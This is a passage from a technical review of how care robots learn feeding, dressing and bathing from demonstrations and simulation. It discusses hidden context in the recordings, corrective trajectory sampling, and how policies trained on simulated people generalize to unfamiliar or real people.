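With $\Gamma = 1$ the mixes are the same, and a larger $\Gamma$ allows a larger difference. Suppose 70 percent of the people served with cups are type 1, so the odds of being type 1 are 7 to 3. The reverse rule requires odds of 3 to 7 among the recorded people, which differ by a factor of about 5.4. Anyone confident that the odds differ by less than a factor of 5 can reject the reverse rule. If the home is evenly split, both rules require the same difference (a factor of 7/3), so any limit that excludes one also excludes the other.

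Their general result, Theorem 5, is weaker. It guarantees that the best policy's frequencies in use are within $\Gamma - 1$ of those in the recordings. Two frequencies can never differ by more than 1, so the guarantee rules out nothing at $\Gamma = 2$.

The researchers also produced the failure in a simulated recommender system, a program that chooses documents for users. The learner had 100 recordings of an optimal expert, but they omitted 20 traits of each user. When the learner served the same mix of users as the expert, imitation reached the optimal score. The score fell as the two mixes diverged, and when one was the mirror image of the other, the learner ended with a catastrophic policy. That policy still looked optimal by the learner's own measure, so a developer who watched only that measure would have had no warning. The researchers deliberately used extreme user distributions, which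 they say are not necessarily realistic.

### When only bodies differ

At the other extreme, everyone has the same reward and only the physical effects of an action differ. For example, a sleeve on the arm counts as success for any person, but a weak arm sags when the sleeve pulls on it. Under Theorem 3, if the reward doesn't depend on $x$ and every kind of person the robot serves also appears in the recordings, then every deterministic policy whose frequencies match the recordings is optimal for the people served.

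The reasoning starts from the fact that, if the reward doesn't depend on the person, the frequencies determine the average reward:

$$v(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}_{\rho_o}(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

A robot that matches the expert's frequencies must therefore get the same reward as the expert got with the recorded people. The proof assumes this is also the best possible reward with the people the robot serves, which is wrong if one group is harder to help than the other.

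An invented feeding task shows that all the assumptions of Theorem 3 can hold without the policy being optimal. People of types P and Q can be fed from the front but not from the side, and people of type R can't be fed from either direction. The expert approaches P and Q from the front and R from the side. A quarter of the recorded people are P, a quarter are Q and half are R, so half of the recordings are frontal successes and half are sideways failures. The robot then serves a home with equal numbers of P and Q and nobody of type R. A policy that approaches P from the front and Q from the side reproduces the recorded mix of approaches and outcomes exactly, but it feeds none of the Q residents, all of whom it could have fed from the front.

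The theorem can be relied on if the best achievable average is the same for the people recorded and the people served, for instance because the expert succeeds with everyone. That condition fails if the recordings show very frail people and the robot will serve stronger ones. If the people served are instead harder to help than those recorded, there may be no policy that matches the recordings, and the theorem then guarantees nothing.

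The assumption about who appears in the recordings matters at least as much in practice. If no one in the recordings has a tremor, the robot has no example of how the expert would respond to one.

Tennenholtz and colleagues tested this extreme on a 15-by-15 grid of rooms, where an agent had to reach a goal worth +1 and avoid a mine worth −1. The recordings omitted the positions of the goal, the mine and the walls, and the researchers shifted only the distribution of walls. The agent did about as well with the shift as without it, because it observed the walls while it practised and could find its own way around them.

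### Why care tasks fall in between

A care recipient's context affects both the reward and the physics, so neither theorem applies exactly. Tennenholtz and colleagues describe a spectrum of difficulty. A larger effect on the physics leaves more traces in the recordings, which help a learner work out which recipient each one shows, while a larger effect on the reward creates more ways to misread what the expert did.

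Tremor is easy to see in the recordings because the head position swings. Suppose that, among the people served, a swing of a given size means a 99 percent chance of tremor, or odds of 99 to 1. If the overall odds of tremor are half as high among the people recorded, Bayes' rule reduces this to 49.5 to 1, which is still a 98 percent chance. The learner could therefore label those recordings itself. Tennenholtz and colleagues derive a general condition for doing this but leave its use to future work.

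A care recipient's preference for a slow spoon shows only in how the caregiver moves. The caregiver might move slowly because the care recipient dislikes speed, but also because the caregiver is tired or the soup is hot.

Whether differences in size change the reward depends on what the recordings contain. If they include the position of the mouth, then "food at the mouth" is the same reward for a tall person and a short one. If they contain only the robot's joint angles, the same arm position succeeds with one person and misses another, so the reward depends on height, which the recordings omit. Recording the mouth's position takes little effort and makes the imitation problem easier.

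Theorem 6 covers the ground between the extremes. Choose one common reward $r_0(s,a)$ for everyone, and let $\epsilon(x)$ be the most by which person $x$'s true reward differs from it. For any policy $\pi_0$ that matches the recordings,

$$v(\pi_0) \;\ge\; v(\pi^*) - \Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho_o}[\epsilon(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho_e}[\epsilon(x)]\Big).$$

If everyone's reward is within $\epsilon$ of the common one, the robot loses at most $2\epsilon$. The proof again uses the expert's reward on the recorded people and the robot's reward on the people it serves, so $v(\pi^*)$ must mean the expert's reward in the recordings.

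In the cup example, the two types have opposite rewards. The best common reward is 0.5 for either side, which gives $\epsilon = 0.5$ and a possible loss of 1, the whole reward. The bound should be tighter for care tasks, since everyone wants to avoid spilled food. But preferences make up 40 to 50 percent of the available reward in Assistax. If two people wanted opposite things from a part of the reward worth 0.4, $\epsilon$ would be 0.2 and the bound would allow a loss of 0.4, which is a weak guarantee for a robot that holds a spoon near someone's face.

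### Corrective trajectory sampling

The picture improves if the robot also receives a reward while it practises, because the reward can settle what the recordings leave open. The obvious way to combine the two is to maximise the reward minus a penalty for differing from the recordings:

$$v(\pi) - \lambda\, D\big(d^{\pi}_{\rho_o} \,\|\, d^{\pi^*}_{\rho_e}\big)$$

$D$ measures the difference between the two sets of frequencies, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. When the recordings come from a different mix of people than the robot serves, this penalty pulls the robot away from the best policy. Suppose the cup robot serves equal numbers of both types, so the expert's rule puts half the cups on the left, but 70 percent of the cups in the recordings are on the left. With $\lambda = 1$ and the chi-squared divergence (the sum of squared differences, each divided by the recorded frequency),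 the policy that best balances reward against the penalty puts the cup on the wrong side for 19 percent of type 2 people, even though the reward is correct.

Tennenholtz and colleagues replaced the fixed mix $\rho_e$ with whichever mix $\rho_s$ makes the penalty smallest:

$$\max_{\pi}\Big[\, v(\pi) - \lambda \min_{\rho_s} D\big(d^{\pi}_{\rho_o} \,\|\, d^{\pi^*}_{\rho_s}\big)\Big]$$

The recordings don't include contexts, so a program can't change the mix of people directly. It can, however, count some recordings more than others. This is corrective trajectory sampling, and it runs as a loop:

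1. The robot attempts the task with simulated people from the mix it will serve, and the program stores every state and action. In the tests, each batch held 19,200 steps, equal to 96 full attempts.
2. An optimiser tries different ways of weighting the recordings, with a budget of 10,000 tries. Each weight applies to a whole recording.
3. For each weighting, the program trains a neural network whose output gives an estimate of $D$, the difference between the robot's steps and the weighted recordings. It keeps the weighting with the smallest estimate.
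4. That network then supplies a bonus. The robot gains for movements that are more common in the weighted recordings than in its own attempts, and loses for movements that it overuses.
5. Proximal policy optimization updates the policy on the reward and the bonus together, and the loop starts again.

The weights apply to whole recordings because each recording shows one person from start to finish. Doubling a recording's weight has the same effect as recording two such people. If the program weighted each step separately, it could combine the start of one person's meal with the end of another's.

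In the cup example, the program would count each leftward recording at 5/7 of its normal weight and each rightward one at 5/3. The weighted recordings then send half the cups left, so the expert's rule no longer incurs a penalty. The reverse rule also sends half the cups left, so it incurs no penalty either. Reweighting only stops the recordings from favouring a wrong rule. The program still has to learn the right one from the reward, which happens quickly here because every cup on the wrong side earns nothing.

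The paper proves that some weighting of the recordings reproduces the mix of people the method needs, provided there are enough recordings and they include every kind of person served. But the weights can also favour particular attempts with the same person, such as the few in which the expert happened to move like the robot. With a small set of recordings, this could make the match look better than it is.

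Theorem 4 proves that the method converges when it calculates frequencies explicitly, but the experiments used neural networks to approximate them. Getting within $\epsilon$ of the best solution takes a number of samples proportional to $1/\epsilon^4$, so halving the error takes sixteen times as many. The proof does not establish whether the recordings speed up learning, which only the experiments address.

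### Tests on four care tasks

The tests used the feeding, drinking, dressing and bed-bathing tasks from Assistive Gym. The expert was a policy trained on the simulator's dense reward. The learning robot had only the sparse reward and practised for 5 million steps, or about 25,000 full attempts, half as many as Erickson and colleagues had used with the dense reward.

Each simulated person had a gender, mass, height, body radius, impairment and set of preferences. The people the robot served followed one distribution. The researchers shifted the distribution of people in the recorded demonstrations, using a shift strength $\beta$ of 0.3 (small) or 0.8 (large).

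The paper describes the shift in two ways. According to the main text, the researchers moved each distribution by an amount proportional to $\beta$, which would make every recorded person slightly different. According to the more detailed appendix, each recorded person came from a shifted distribution with probability $\beta$ and from the ordinary one otherwise. This difference matters for the correction because, in the appendix's version, even the large shift leaves about one recording in five from the same distribution as the people served, and the optimiser can give those recordings more weight.

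The appendix lists the settings for one of the shifted distributions. Combining them in these proportions gives the following groups:

| Feature | People served | Recorded people, $\beta = 0.3$ | Recorded people, $\beta = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 30% | 45% | 70% |
| Tremor | 20% | 35% | 60% |
| Limited movement | 40% | 31% | 16% |
| Weakness | 30% | 24% | 14% |
| No impairment | 10% | 10% | 10% |
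| Average height (served = 1) | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.08 |

In the fully shifted distribution, average mass also rises by 10 kg for each gender. The height scale has a listed variance of 0.1, which would mean a standard deviation of 32 percent of the average height. No human population varies that much, so the variances in the table may actually be standard deviations.

The simulator represents preferences as weights on its penalties. Among the people served, these weights stay within about 10 percent of the simulator's usual values. Some vary far more in the shifted distribution. For example, the weight on food entering the mouth too fast ranges from 0.4 to 2.1, compared with 0.9 to 1.1 for the people served. The weight on the speed of the robot's tool doesn't change. The people served therefore wanted nearly the same things, which makes these tests easier than a real care home would be.

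Tennenholtz and colleagues averaged each result over five runs with different random seeds and published training curves, not a table of final success rates. They report that the shift strongly affected performance in most tasks. In feeding, drinking and dressing, its strength had a large effect on whether the robot got the spoon or cup to the mouth or the sleeve to the hand. They attribute this to the changed distribution of size, movement and preferences, "and thus of the goal". That is plausible, but they changed all these features together, so the tests can't show which ones hurt performance.

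The recordings still helped even when nobody corrected for the shift. In all four tasks, robots learned better policies with the recordings than with the same learning method alone. The researchers are more cautious about the correction, which they say "may significantly improve" performance in these tasks.

The recordings may help less in other settings. The robots without them had only the sparse reward, so any information about where the mouth is would have been valuable. A dense reward provides the same information, and the expert had learned from one.

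The recordings, practice and final scoring all took place in one simulator, with the same physics, the same exact sensor readings and the same kind of simulated person. The robot also practised throughout with the same mix of people used for scoring. The results therefore measure how much a skewed set of recordings hinders learning, but not how much performance would drop on a real robot or how a finished policy copes with someone new.

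### Later work on hidden context

Tennenholtz and colleagues presented the work at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2022. Their robot observes each person's context when in use, so in a real home someone would have to enter that context correctly. Several later papers instead have the robot infer the context as it goes along.

Swamy (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, proves that a policy that uses its whole history can recover from poor early actions if the training method lets it practise. Such a policy may start with too little information about the person, but it can gather more during the attempt and then act as the expert would. Methods that only copy recordings treat the learner's own past mistakes as if the expert had made them. A feeding robot that starts slowly because it lacks information might then treat its slow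 start as evidence that the person prefers to be fed slowly. On several simulated control tasks, the copying methods did worse with access to the history than without it.

*Deconfounding Imitation Learning* (2022) trains one model to infer what the expert knew, then a policy that uses the inference. Under strong assumptions, demonstrations alone are enough to identify the right policy. The practical version relaxes these assumptions but needs exploration data, which are recordings of the learner trying things out. This data is easy to collect in a simulator, but few care recipients would volunteer to help collect it.

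Asking an expert for help during training can make a learner worse if the expert has information the learner lacks. *Distilling Realizable Students from Unrealizable Teachers* (2025) gives the example of a coin in one of three closed boxes. The teacher knows which box holds the coin, but the student has to search. If the student asks for demonstrations at random moments, it collects more and more behaviour that it can't reproduce without the teacher's knowledge, and its policy gets worse. Asking only at critical moments keeps the training stable. A caregiver who knows about a resident's painful shoulder likewise has information that the robot lacks.

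Some hidden influences are unknown to the expert as well. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) separates these from the expert's private knowledge, which it allows to change during an attempt, as when a caregiver notices that someone has begun to tire. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) explains that the expert's private knowledge is worth inferring from the history, whereas noise that nobody observed creates false correlations. In an example from *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), an expert controller senses the direction its torso faces and moves its joints accordingly. The recordings omit that direction but include a compass reading, which depends on both the direction and an unrecorded wind. The reading correlates with the expert's actions but influences nothing, so a learner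 that relies on it would go wrong when the wind changes.

*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) studies the more basic question of when imitation is possible at all if the expert and the learner observe different things. In its example, a driver hears car horns, but the demonstrations are recorded on silent video. A feeding robot trained on silent video would likewise miss coughs.

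Some of this work does not allow for changes in the mix of people. *Sequential Decision Making with Expert Demonstrations under Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2024) uses recordings to estimate how common each type of goal is, and a learner starts from that estimate and refines it through experience. The method assumes that goals in use come from the same distribution as those in the recordings, which is not true in the cup example.

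Bo and Ghassami (2026), in *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, do allow the distribution to change between the recordings and use. The recordings contain noisy measurements of something the expert took into account. They show that plain copying can then learn a systematically biased policy, whether it uses these measurements or ignores them. Their method treats the measurements as indirect evidence of the true value, and it needs neither a reward nor further questions to the expert. It performed better than plain copying on partly simulated data from hospital patients. In a care robot, the noisy measurement could be a pain score that a nurse entered last month, or a camera's estimate of where the mouth is.

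## How do policies trained with simulated people fare with unfamiliar ones?

Tennenholtz and colleagues tested each robot on the same mix of simulated people it had trained with. A care robot in use meets someone new, usually after its training has ended. Researchers can imitate this by holding back some simulated people until training ends. A 2020 study went further and put real people into the simulator.

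### Real people in a simulated room

*Assistive VR Gym* (Erickson, Gu and Kemp, 2020) connected Assistive Gym to a virtual-reality headset. Participants sat in a real wheelchair, or lay on a bed for the bathing task, and watched a simulated robot approach them. The headset's position set the pose of the simulated person's head and waist, and two handheld controllers set the pose of the arms. The policy therefore had to respond to real people's movements, but the robot made no physical contact with them.

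The researchers first tested slightly modified versions of the policies they had released with Assistive Gym. They had trained those policies with two average simulated bodies that held still during each attempt. Eight able-bodied adults aged 19 to 24 tried feeding, drinking, scratching and bed bathing with two robots, the PR2 and the wheelchair-mounted Jaco. The participants were free to move, and the researchers told them what to achieve but not how to do it. A feeding or drinking attempt succeeded if at least 75 percent of the food or water entered the mouth.

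After seeing early failures in pilot sessions, the researchers also trained a revised set of policies. The table gives success rates for both sets.

| Task and robot | Original policy, simulated people | Original policy, real people | Revised policy, real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding, PR2 | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Feeding, Jaco | 75% | 63% | 45% |
| Drinking, PR2 | 59% | 75% | 75% |
| Drinking, Jaco | 32% | 0% | 42% |
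| Scratching, PR2 | 35% | 25% | 45% |
| Scratching, Jaco | 48% | 0% | 62% |
| Bathing, PR2 | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Bathing, Jaco | 28% | 0% | 0% |

Each simulated success rate comes from 100 attempts, and each real one from only eight. If the Jaco's true success rate at drinking were still 32 percent, the chance of eight straight failures would be about one in 20, so its zero in the real trials could be bad luck. For scratching, at 48 percent, the chance would be roughly one in 200. The PR2's perfect score in feeding could also be luck, or the participants may have helped by leaning towards the spoon, which many people who need feeding can't do.

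In the worst failures, the Jaco moved its arm behind the wheelchair instead of scratching, and the PR2 moved away from the person it was supposed to wash. Both policies received the positions of the person's shoulder, elbow and wrist, so a camera error can't explain these failures. The more likely cause is that the positions were unlike any in the networks' training.

Erickson and colleagues traced the failures mainly to two simplifications in the simulated people, whose torso heights and waist joint angles were fixed. In the revised training, they chose a random torso height for each attempt, from 50 to 70 cm for men and 44 to 64 cm for women, and set each of the three waist joints at a random angle of up to 10 degrees either way. They changed both together, so the study can't show which mattered more.

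The revised Jaco policies did much better at drinking and scratching. They succeeded less often at feeding, although their average reward there barely changed (37 before, 36 after). With only eight attempts, that drop may mean little. Some of the reported success rates also can't be simple counts, because eight yes-or-no attempts can only produce multiples of 12.5 percent, which 42 and 45 are not.

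Participants rated the revised policies significantly higher for success, comfort and expected safety. However, they always practiced with a revised policy before each task, which may have given these policies an advantage.

The two sets of policies had performed about equally well with simulated people, so a developer who tested only in simulation would have had no reason to prefer the revised set or to suspect that the original would fail.

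The participants' torsos measured between 51 and 58 cm, within the revised training range. The study supports widening the simulated population to include the people a robot will serve, but it doesn't show how the revised policies perform with people who are still outside that population.

### Estimating the person from their movements

Training with a wider range of bodies helps with differences that the robot can measure. Other parts of the goal are hidden, such as where a person itches or whether they dislike fast movement. *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks* (He, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) introduced PALM (Prediction-based Assistive Latent eMbedding), which uses the person's movements to estimate these hidden parts.

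They first needed a varied group of simulated people. It's hard to write rules for how each one should behave, so they trained them instead. For each itch position, a simulated person and a robot practised together, both with access to the position, and shared a reward for scratching it. The simulated person also paid a penalty for effort, so that training maximised

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t) - c_p \lVert a^H_t \rVert^2\Big],$$

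where $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are the movements of the person and the robot. A larger $c_p$ produces a person who does less. With a small $c_p$ the simulated people swung their arms more and were more likely to scratch themselves than to offer the itch to the robot.

The researchers then kept these people fixed and trained a new robot that had no access to the itch position. The earlier robots served as teachers. At each step, training compared the new robot's movement with the one the teacher would have made, and He and colleagues found this essential for learning to scratch. The new robot's control system has two parts:

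1. The encoder is a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward. It takes the last four time steps of observations and of the person's and robot's movements, and compresses them into four numbers, $z_t$. These are its estimate of the person.
2. The policy takes the current observation and $z_t$, and computes the robot's next movement.

A third network, the decoder $D$, is there only to train the encoder. It predicts the person's next movement from $z_t$, and training reduces the error

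$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = \lVert D(z_t) - a^H_{t+1} \rVert^2 + c_{\text{KL}}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_t)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}\big).$$

The first term is the squared prediction error. The second keeps the distribution of estimates, $q$, close to a normal distribution $\mathcal{N}$, which encourages similar estimates for similar people.

Another way to train an encoder is to give each simulated person a label, or the coordinates of their itch, and teach the encoder to recover it. This worked for a walking robot that had to infer the friction of the ground and the weight of its load, but a person's habits have no obvious coordinates. The encoder can also learn to predict the reward. However, a low reward is ambiguous, because scratching the wrong place earns little whoever the person is, and a robot in use doesn't receive the simulator's reward.

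The person's next movement avoids both problems because a camera can track it, and it also allows test-time adaptation without a reward. In the experiments, the trained robot first worked with a new simulated person for 25 attempts, which took 150 seconds by the researchers' count. The program then adjusted the encoder and decoder in one to five small steps so that they predicted this person's movements better. The policy stayed the same, so adaptation can help only if a better estimate of the person makes the existing policy choose a better movement. Even if the robot learned to predict exactly when someone will flinch, its policy might not include a suitable response.

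### Familiar against unfamiliar people

The simplest test was a two-dimensional reaching task. A robot arm had to push a simulated person, represented by a point, to a target that only the person could observe. When the arm made contact, the person pushed back, and for every person the target lay a quarter turn clockwise from the direction of that push. The robot trained with 36 simulated people whose targets covered three quarters of a circle, and the researchers tested it with 12 others whose targets were in the remaining quarter.

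In the scratching tests, people with itches on a quarter of the arm were held back from training. In the first set of people, itches occurred only along a line, and in the second they occurred across the whole area of the arm. The third set added people with three levels of effort. Body size didn't vary in any set. In the goal function, these tests mainly changed $p$, the point the robot had to reach, which was hidden from the robot.

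The table compares PALM, before any adaptation, with a plain recurrent network that passes its memory straight to the policy and doesn't predict the person's movements. Each score is the method's reward divided by the reward of an oracle, a policy with access to the hidden information.

| Test | PALM, familiar | PALM, unfamiliar | Plain recurrent, familiar | Plain recurrent, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
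| Reaching | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Itches on a line | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| Itches on the whole arm | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Whole arm, three effort levels | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

In the reaching task, PALM lost almost half its score with unfamiliar people, even though the rule connecting push and target hadn't changed. It had apparently learned the rule only for the directions it was trained on. With unfamiliar people, it still did better than the plain network in every test.

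For itches on a line, choosing between the two methods by their scores with familiar people would have meant picking the wrong one. The plain network scored slightly higher than PALM with familiar people (0.79 to 0.75), but about half as high as PALM with unfamiliar people.

The size of the drop is also misleading. In the hardest set, the plain network's score dropped by only 0.02, the smallest drop in the table, because it was already low with the people it had trained with. PALM's drop shrank from 0.27 in the first scratching set to 0.09 in the third, even though its score with unfamiliar people fell from 0.48 to 0.25. For a new care recipient, the score with unfamiliar people matters more than the drop, which mainly helps a developer find the reason for a poor score. If scores are low with both familiar and unfamiliar people, the robot has not learned the task well, and a better estimate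 of the person may not help much.

Adaptation slightly raised the score with unfamiliar people, from 0.38 to 0.43 in the reaching task and by 0.01 to 0.03 in the scratching sets. Some of these gains are smaller than the variation between the three random seeds.

They also removed parts of the method to find out what each contributed. Without the prediction objective, the score for itches on a line was 0.50, compared with 0.48 for the full method before adaptation and 0.51 after it. The objective helped more in the reaching task, where the score was 0.38 with it and 0.30 without it. Training the encoder first and then freezing it cut the score for itches on a line to 0.21. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from training the encoder and policy together, because the robot's movements determine what the person's reactions reveal.

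He et al. also tested PALM on a bed-bathing task, where its advantage was smaller. They suggest that a robot could do well on this task by staying in contact with the forearm while the simulated person turned the arm to bring the right patch under the sponge. A robot can therefore perform well with a helpful simulated person even if it has inferred little.

PALM has two main limits, according to He and colleagues. It works best with people similar to those in training and has no safe fallback policy, so they expect it to fail with a person who works against the robot. They also had no systematic way to generate diverse and realistic human movement, and they propose using data from real users to build the training population.

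### When the robot's reward leaves out preferences

PALM's simulated people and robots shared one reward, and the robot only lacked some information about it. Qin, Ban and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Human-Aware Robot Policies for Adaptive Assistance*, gave the two different rewards. The robot's covered only the task, such as getting food into the mouth, while the simulated person's also included preferences:

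$$r_R = r_{\text{task}}, \qquad r_H = r_{\text{task}} + r_{\text{pref}}$$

The preferences consisted of three penalties from Assistive Gym: for spilling, force away from the target and force above about 10 newtons. The main feeding experiment used four types of person, who weighted these penalties differently. For example, one strongly disliked both high force and spills, while another hated spills but hardly minded force. The weight on high force ranged from 0.005 to 5.

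The robot and the simulated person trained together, and two added modules helped the robot make up for the missing part of its reward:

1. A motion predictor used recent joint positions to forecast where the person would move over the next 5 to 10 steps, and passed the forecast to the robot's policy. It looked further ahead early in an attempt, when the spoon was still far away.
2. A preference estimator examined the spills and forces in recent attempts and sampled weights that could explain them. It blended these with its earlier estimates.
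3. Once the robot succeeded often enough at the task, the program added the estimated preference reward to the robot's own.

The second step depends on an uncertain assumption. Both partners contribute to the attempts, so a spill may show only that the robot is clumsy, not how much the person minds spills. The researchers argue that the estimates become more reliable as training continues because behaviour becomes more consistent.

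The table gives their main results for feeding and drinking with the Sawyer arm. The feeding figures are averages over the four types of person. PPO is proximal policy optimization, the standard method in Assistive Gym. The last three columns are penalty scores, so lower is better, but they can't be converted into newtons.

| Task and method | Success | Spill penalty | Penalty for force away from target | Penalty for high force |
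|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding, PPO with task reward only | 98.8% | 2.67 | 1.42 | 4.65 |
| Feeding, PPO sharing the person's full reward | 100% | 0.41 | 0.76 | 2.10 |
| Feeding, with both modules | 100% | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Drinking, PPO with task reward only | 90% | 53.0 | 2.36 | 0.60 |
| Drinking, with both modules | 100% | 16.5 | 0.39 | 0.31 |

Success rates alone don't show most of the difference in feeding. The robot with only the task reward fed people almost every time, but it spilled about four times as much as the robot with both modules, and its penalty for high force was more than fourteen times as large. The size of this last difference needs some caution, because elsewhere Qin and colleagues give the high-force penalty for the same PPO baseline as 18.58, which is four times 4.65 and so probably a total over the four types of person.

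Predicting motion accounted for most of the improvement in the person's total reward, which rose from 109.1 with PPO to 118.2 with the motion predictor alone and 118.7 with both modules. The preference estimator had a clearer effect on spills, reducing the penalty from 2.90 to 0.65.

The researchers report no test with a simulated person held back from training, so these results apply only to familiar people. The estimated preferences affect only the reward, and the policy doesn't receive them as an input. After training, the robot can keep forecasting a new person's movements, but it can't use a new estimate of their preferences until someone retrains it, and a training run for feeding took about 12 hours. The method might suit a robot that trains for one known person, but the results don't show that a robot can learn a stranger's preferences during a meal.

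### Unfamiliar preferences

In Assistax, Hinckeldey and colleagues trained the robot with 5 of the simulated people and tested it with the other 625. The people all had the same body size but differed in their preferences for force, speed and repeated contact, their impairments, and the habits each had formed while training with an original robot partner.

The five were deliberately chosen to make the test hard. They gave the highest weight to speed, so the robot had little practice with anyone who cared mainly about force. Its rewards were significantly lower with the unfamiliar people, and almost all of the difference came from the preference part of the reward. The robot still did the task about as well, but in a way that suited the new people less.

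The robot received every person's preferences as inputs, so missing information doesn't explain its difficulty with unfamiliar people. But training included only five people, so the network saw only five sets of preference values. A network can fit five cases without learning general rules, such as using a lighter touch when the force range is lower. An accurate questionnaire would therefore not be enough for a care recipient whose answers differ from those in training.

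The gap shrank markedly when the researchers trained the robot with more people, or chose the training and test groups at random from the same population. That is encouraging for anyone who can describe future users well enough to simulate them. But a random split also makes the robot look better than a test with people who want something different from the people in training.

A simulated partner's habits can cause trouble even when preferences don't change. A robot trained with one very consistent partner can come to depend on that partner lifting an arm or turning the head at a certain moment. In a separate test, Hinckeldey and colleagues paired 32 robots with one another's simulated partners. Some strategies were incompatible, and in one task a particular pair performed well only with each other.

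### New obstacles and physical support

An unfamiliar situation can also combine familiar parts. *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) tested such combinations in Assistive Gym with a Sawyer arm. It crossed three tasks (feeding, drinking and scratching) with ten positions for a pillar that the robot had to avoid, which gave 30 settings. The robot had expert recordings for some settings and had to perform in others. For example, it might have recordings of feeding with the pillar on the left and drinking with the pillar on the right, but have to feed with the pillar on the right.

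The researchers varied obstacles and tasks but not bodies. They use "goal" to mean the task, so their unfamiliar goals are unfamiliar tasks, not new mouth positions or preferences.

Their method is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. It learns one encoder for the obstacle setting, $\Phi_d$, and another for the task, $\Phi_g$. For a state $s$ at a given phase of the attempt, the inferred reward is

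$$\hat R(s) = \Phi_d(s)\cdot z_d + \Phi_g(s)\cdot z_g,$$

where $z_d$ is the average of the expert's encoded states with the same obstacle at that phase, and $z_g$ is the average for the same task. The reward is high when the robot's state resembles both. Because the two parts are separate, the program can take $z_d$ from recordings of one task and $z_g$ from recordings with a different pillar.

In the unfamiliar combinations, ConTraIRL succeeded in 62 percent of attempts, against 4 to 31 percent for three alternatives. The best alternative completed the task only half as often as ConTraIRL, even though it earned nearly as much reward (0.61 of the expert's, compared with 0.70).

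However, the robot was still learning in the new setting, where it practised and received a sample of states from an expert attempt, normally 20 percent of one recording. In a simulated running task, Gui and colleagues found that performance fell from 0.95 of the expert's reward to 0.53 when they halved that sample, and to 0.04 without it. If someone extended the method to people's bodies, a caregiver would probably have to demonstrate part of a meal with each new person. The recordings would also have to include that person's size, since the method recombines known values and isn't designed for a body outside their range.

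*Learning to Assist* (Shibata, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2026) covers heavier physical help, such as supporting and lifting someone from a floor, chair or bed. Its AssistMimic system trains a simulated helper and a simulated recipient together to reproduce motion-capture recordings of two people. The researchers weakened the recipient so that it needed the help, limiting the torque of certain joints and halving the strength with which those joints correct their position.

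A recipient who is weaker than the recorded person soon ends up in a different pose, and a helper that followed the recording exactly would reach for a body that isn't there. AssistMimic therefore moves the helper's hand targets with the recipient:

$$\text{hand target} = \text{current position of the recipient's nearest joint} + \text{recorded offset}$$

The nearest joint is the one closest to the hand in the recording. If the recipient's shoulder is 10 cm lower than in the recording, the target for a hand under that shoulder also drops by 10 cm. This is like aiming a spoon at the recipient's measured mouth position instead of an average one, except that the target keeps updating while the two are close together.

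Shibata and colleagues report success rates of 83 percent and 73 percent on two collections of recorded interactions. The recorded movement and the recipient's pose varied, but the settings that imposed weakness were fixed. The tasks did not include feeding, drinking or dressing. The helper and recipient also trained together, so the success rates don't measure how the helper would do with a recipient who had learned to move with someone else.

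## What happens when learned dressing policies meet real people?

Simulated cloth tends to stretch more and catch less than real cloth, so a dressing policy can perform better in simulation than in reality. Two research groups, one in Pittsburgh and one based mainly in Hong Kong, tested learned policies on people between 2023 and 2026, first with participants who kept their arms still and later with participants who moved them. In all the trials, the robot started with the garment in its gripper and pulled one sleeve up one arm.

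### Why a sleeve is harder than a spoon

During dressing, the sleeve, the robot and the person's own body block the camera's view of the arm. *Personalized Robot-assisted Dressing using User Modeling in Latent Spaces* (Zhang, Cully and Demiris, 2017) describes these blocked views as the main obstacle to accounting for a person's movements. Most dressing systems at the time ignored those movements, so their planned paths often failed.

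The sleeve's path up the arm also bends at the elbow. If the gripper turns too early, the fabric bunches there and stops.

When a sleeve snags, a small position error becomes a force on the arm. If the caught sleeve resists with 2 newtons per centimetre of stretch (an invented figure), a gripper that moves another 3 cm pulls on the arm with 6 newtons, while the camera image hardly changes.

Liu, Han and Wang (2026) explain in *Dual-Arm Robot-Assisted Dressing with Differentiable Clothing Simulation* that once the first sleeve of a coat is on, it holds the rest of the garment against the body and limits where the second sleeve can go. Tests with one sleeve leave out this difficulty. Hospital gowns, which many studies use, are easier to put on because they are loose and open at the back.

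### Arms that stay still

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *One Policy to Dress Them All*, trained a single policy for many bodies, arm poses and garments. Its input is a point cloud, the set of points that a depth camera measures on visible surfaces, with each point labelled as garment, arm or gripper. It outputs a small shift and rotation of the gripper. The camera records the arm before dressing starts, and the policy keeps using that recording after the sleeve has covered the arm, so the person has to hold still.

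The reward first increases as the sleeve opening gets closer to the fingers. Once the sleeve is on, it depends on how much of the arm is covered:

$$r = \text{covered length of forearm} + 5 \times \text{covered length of upper arm}$$

The factor of 5 encourages the policy to turn at the elbow. The policy is also penalized for applying high force, bringing the gripper within 1 cm of the arm, or letting the garment drift away from the arm.

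Training had three steps:

1. The researchers generated simulated people between 1.5 and 1.9 metres tall, varied three joint angles of the arm over 40 to 50 degrees each, and used five garments. They split the poses into 27 ranges and trained a separate "teacher" policy for each by reinforcement learning.
2. They trained one "student" policy on the reward and on the teachers' movements, a technique called distillation. A policy trained directly on all the poses did much worse.
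3. They trained the student again with degraded point clouds, a form of domain randomization that left the simulated physics alone. The program removed points, shrank or swelled the garment's outline and misplaced the gripper by up to 3 cm.

In the last step the student minimised

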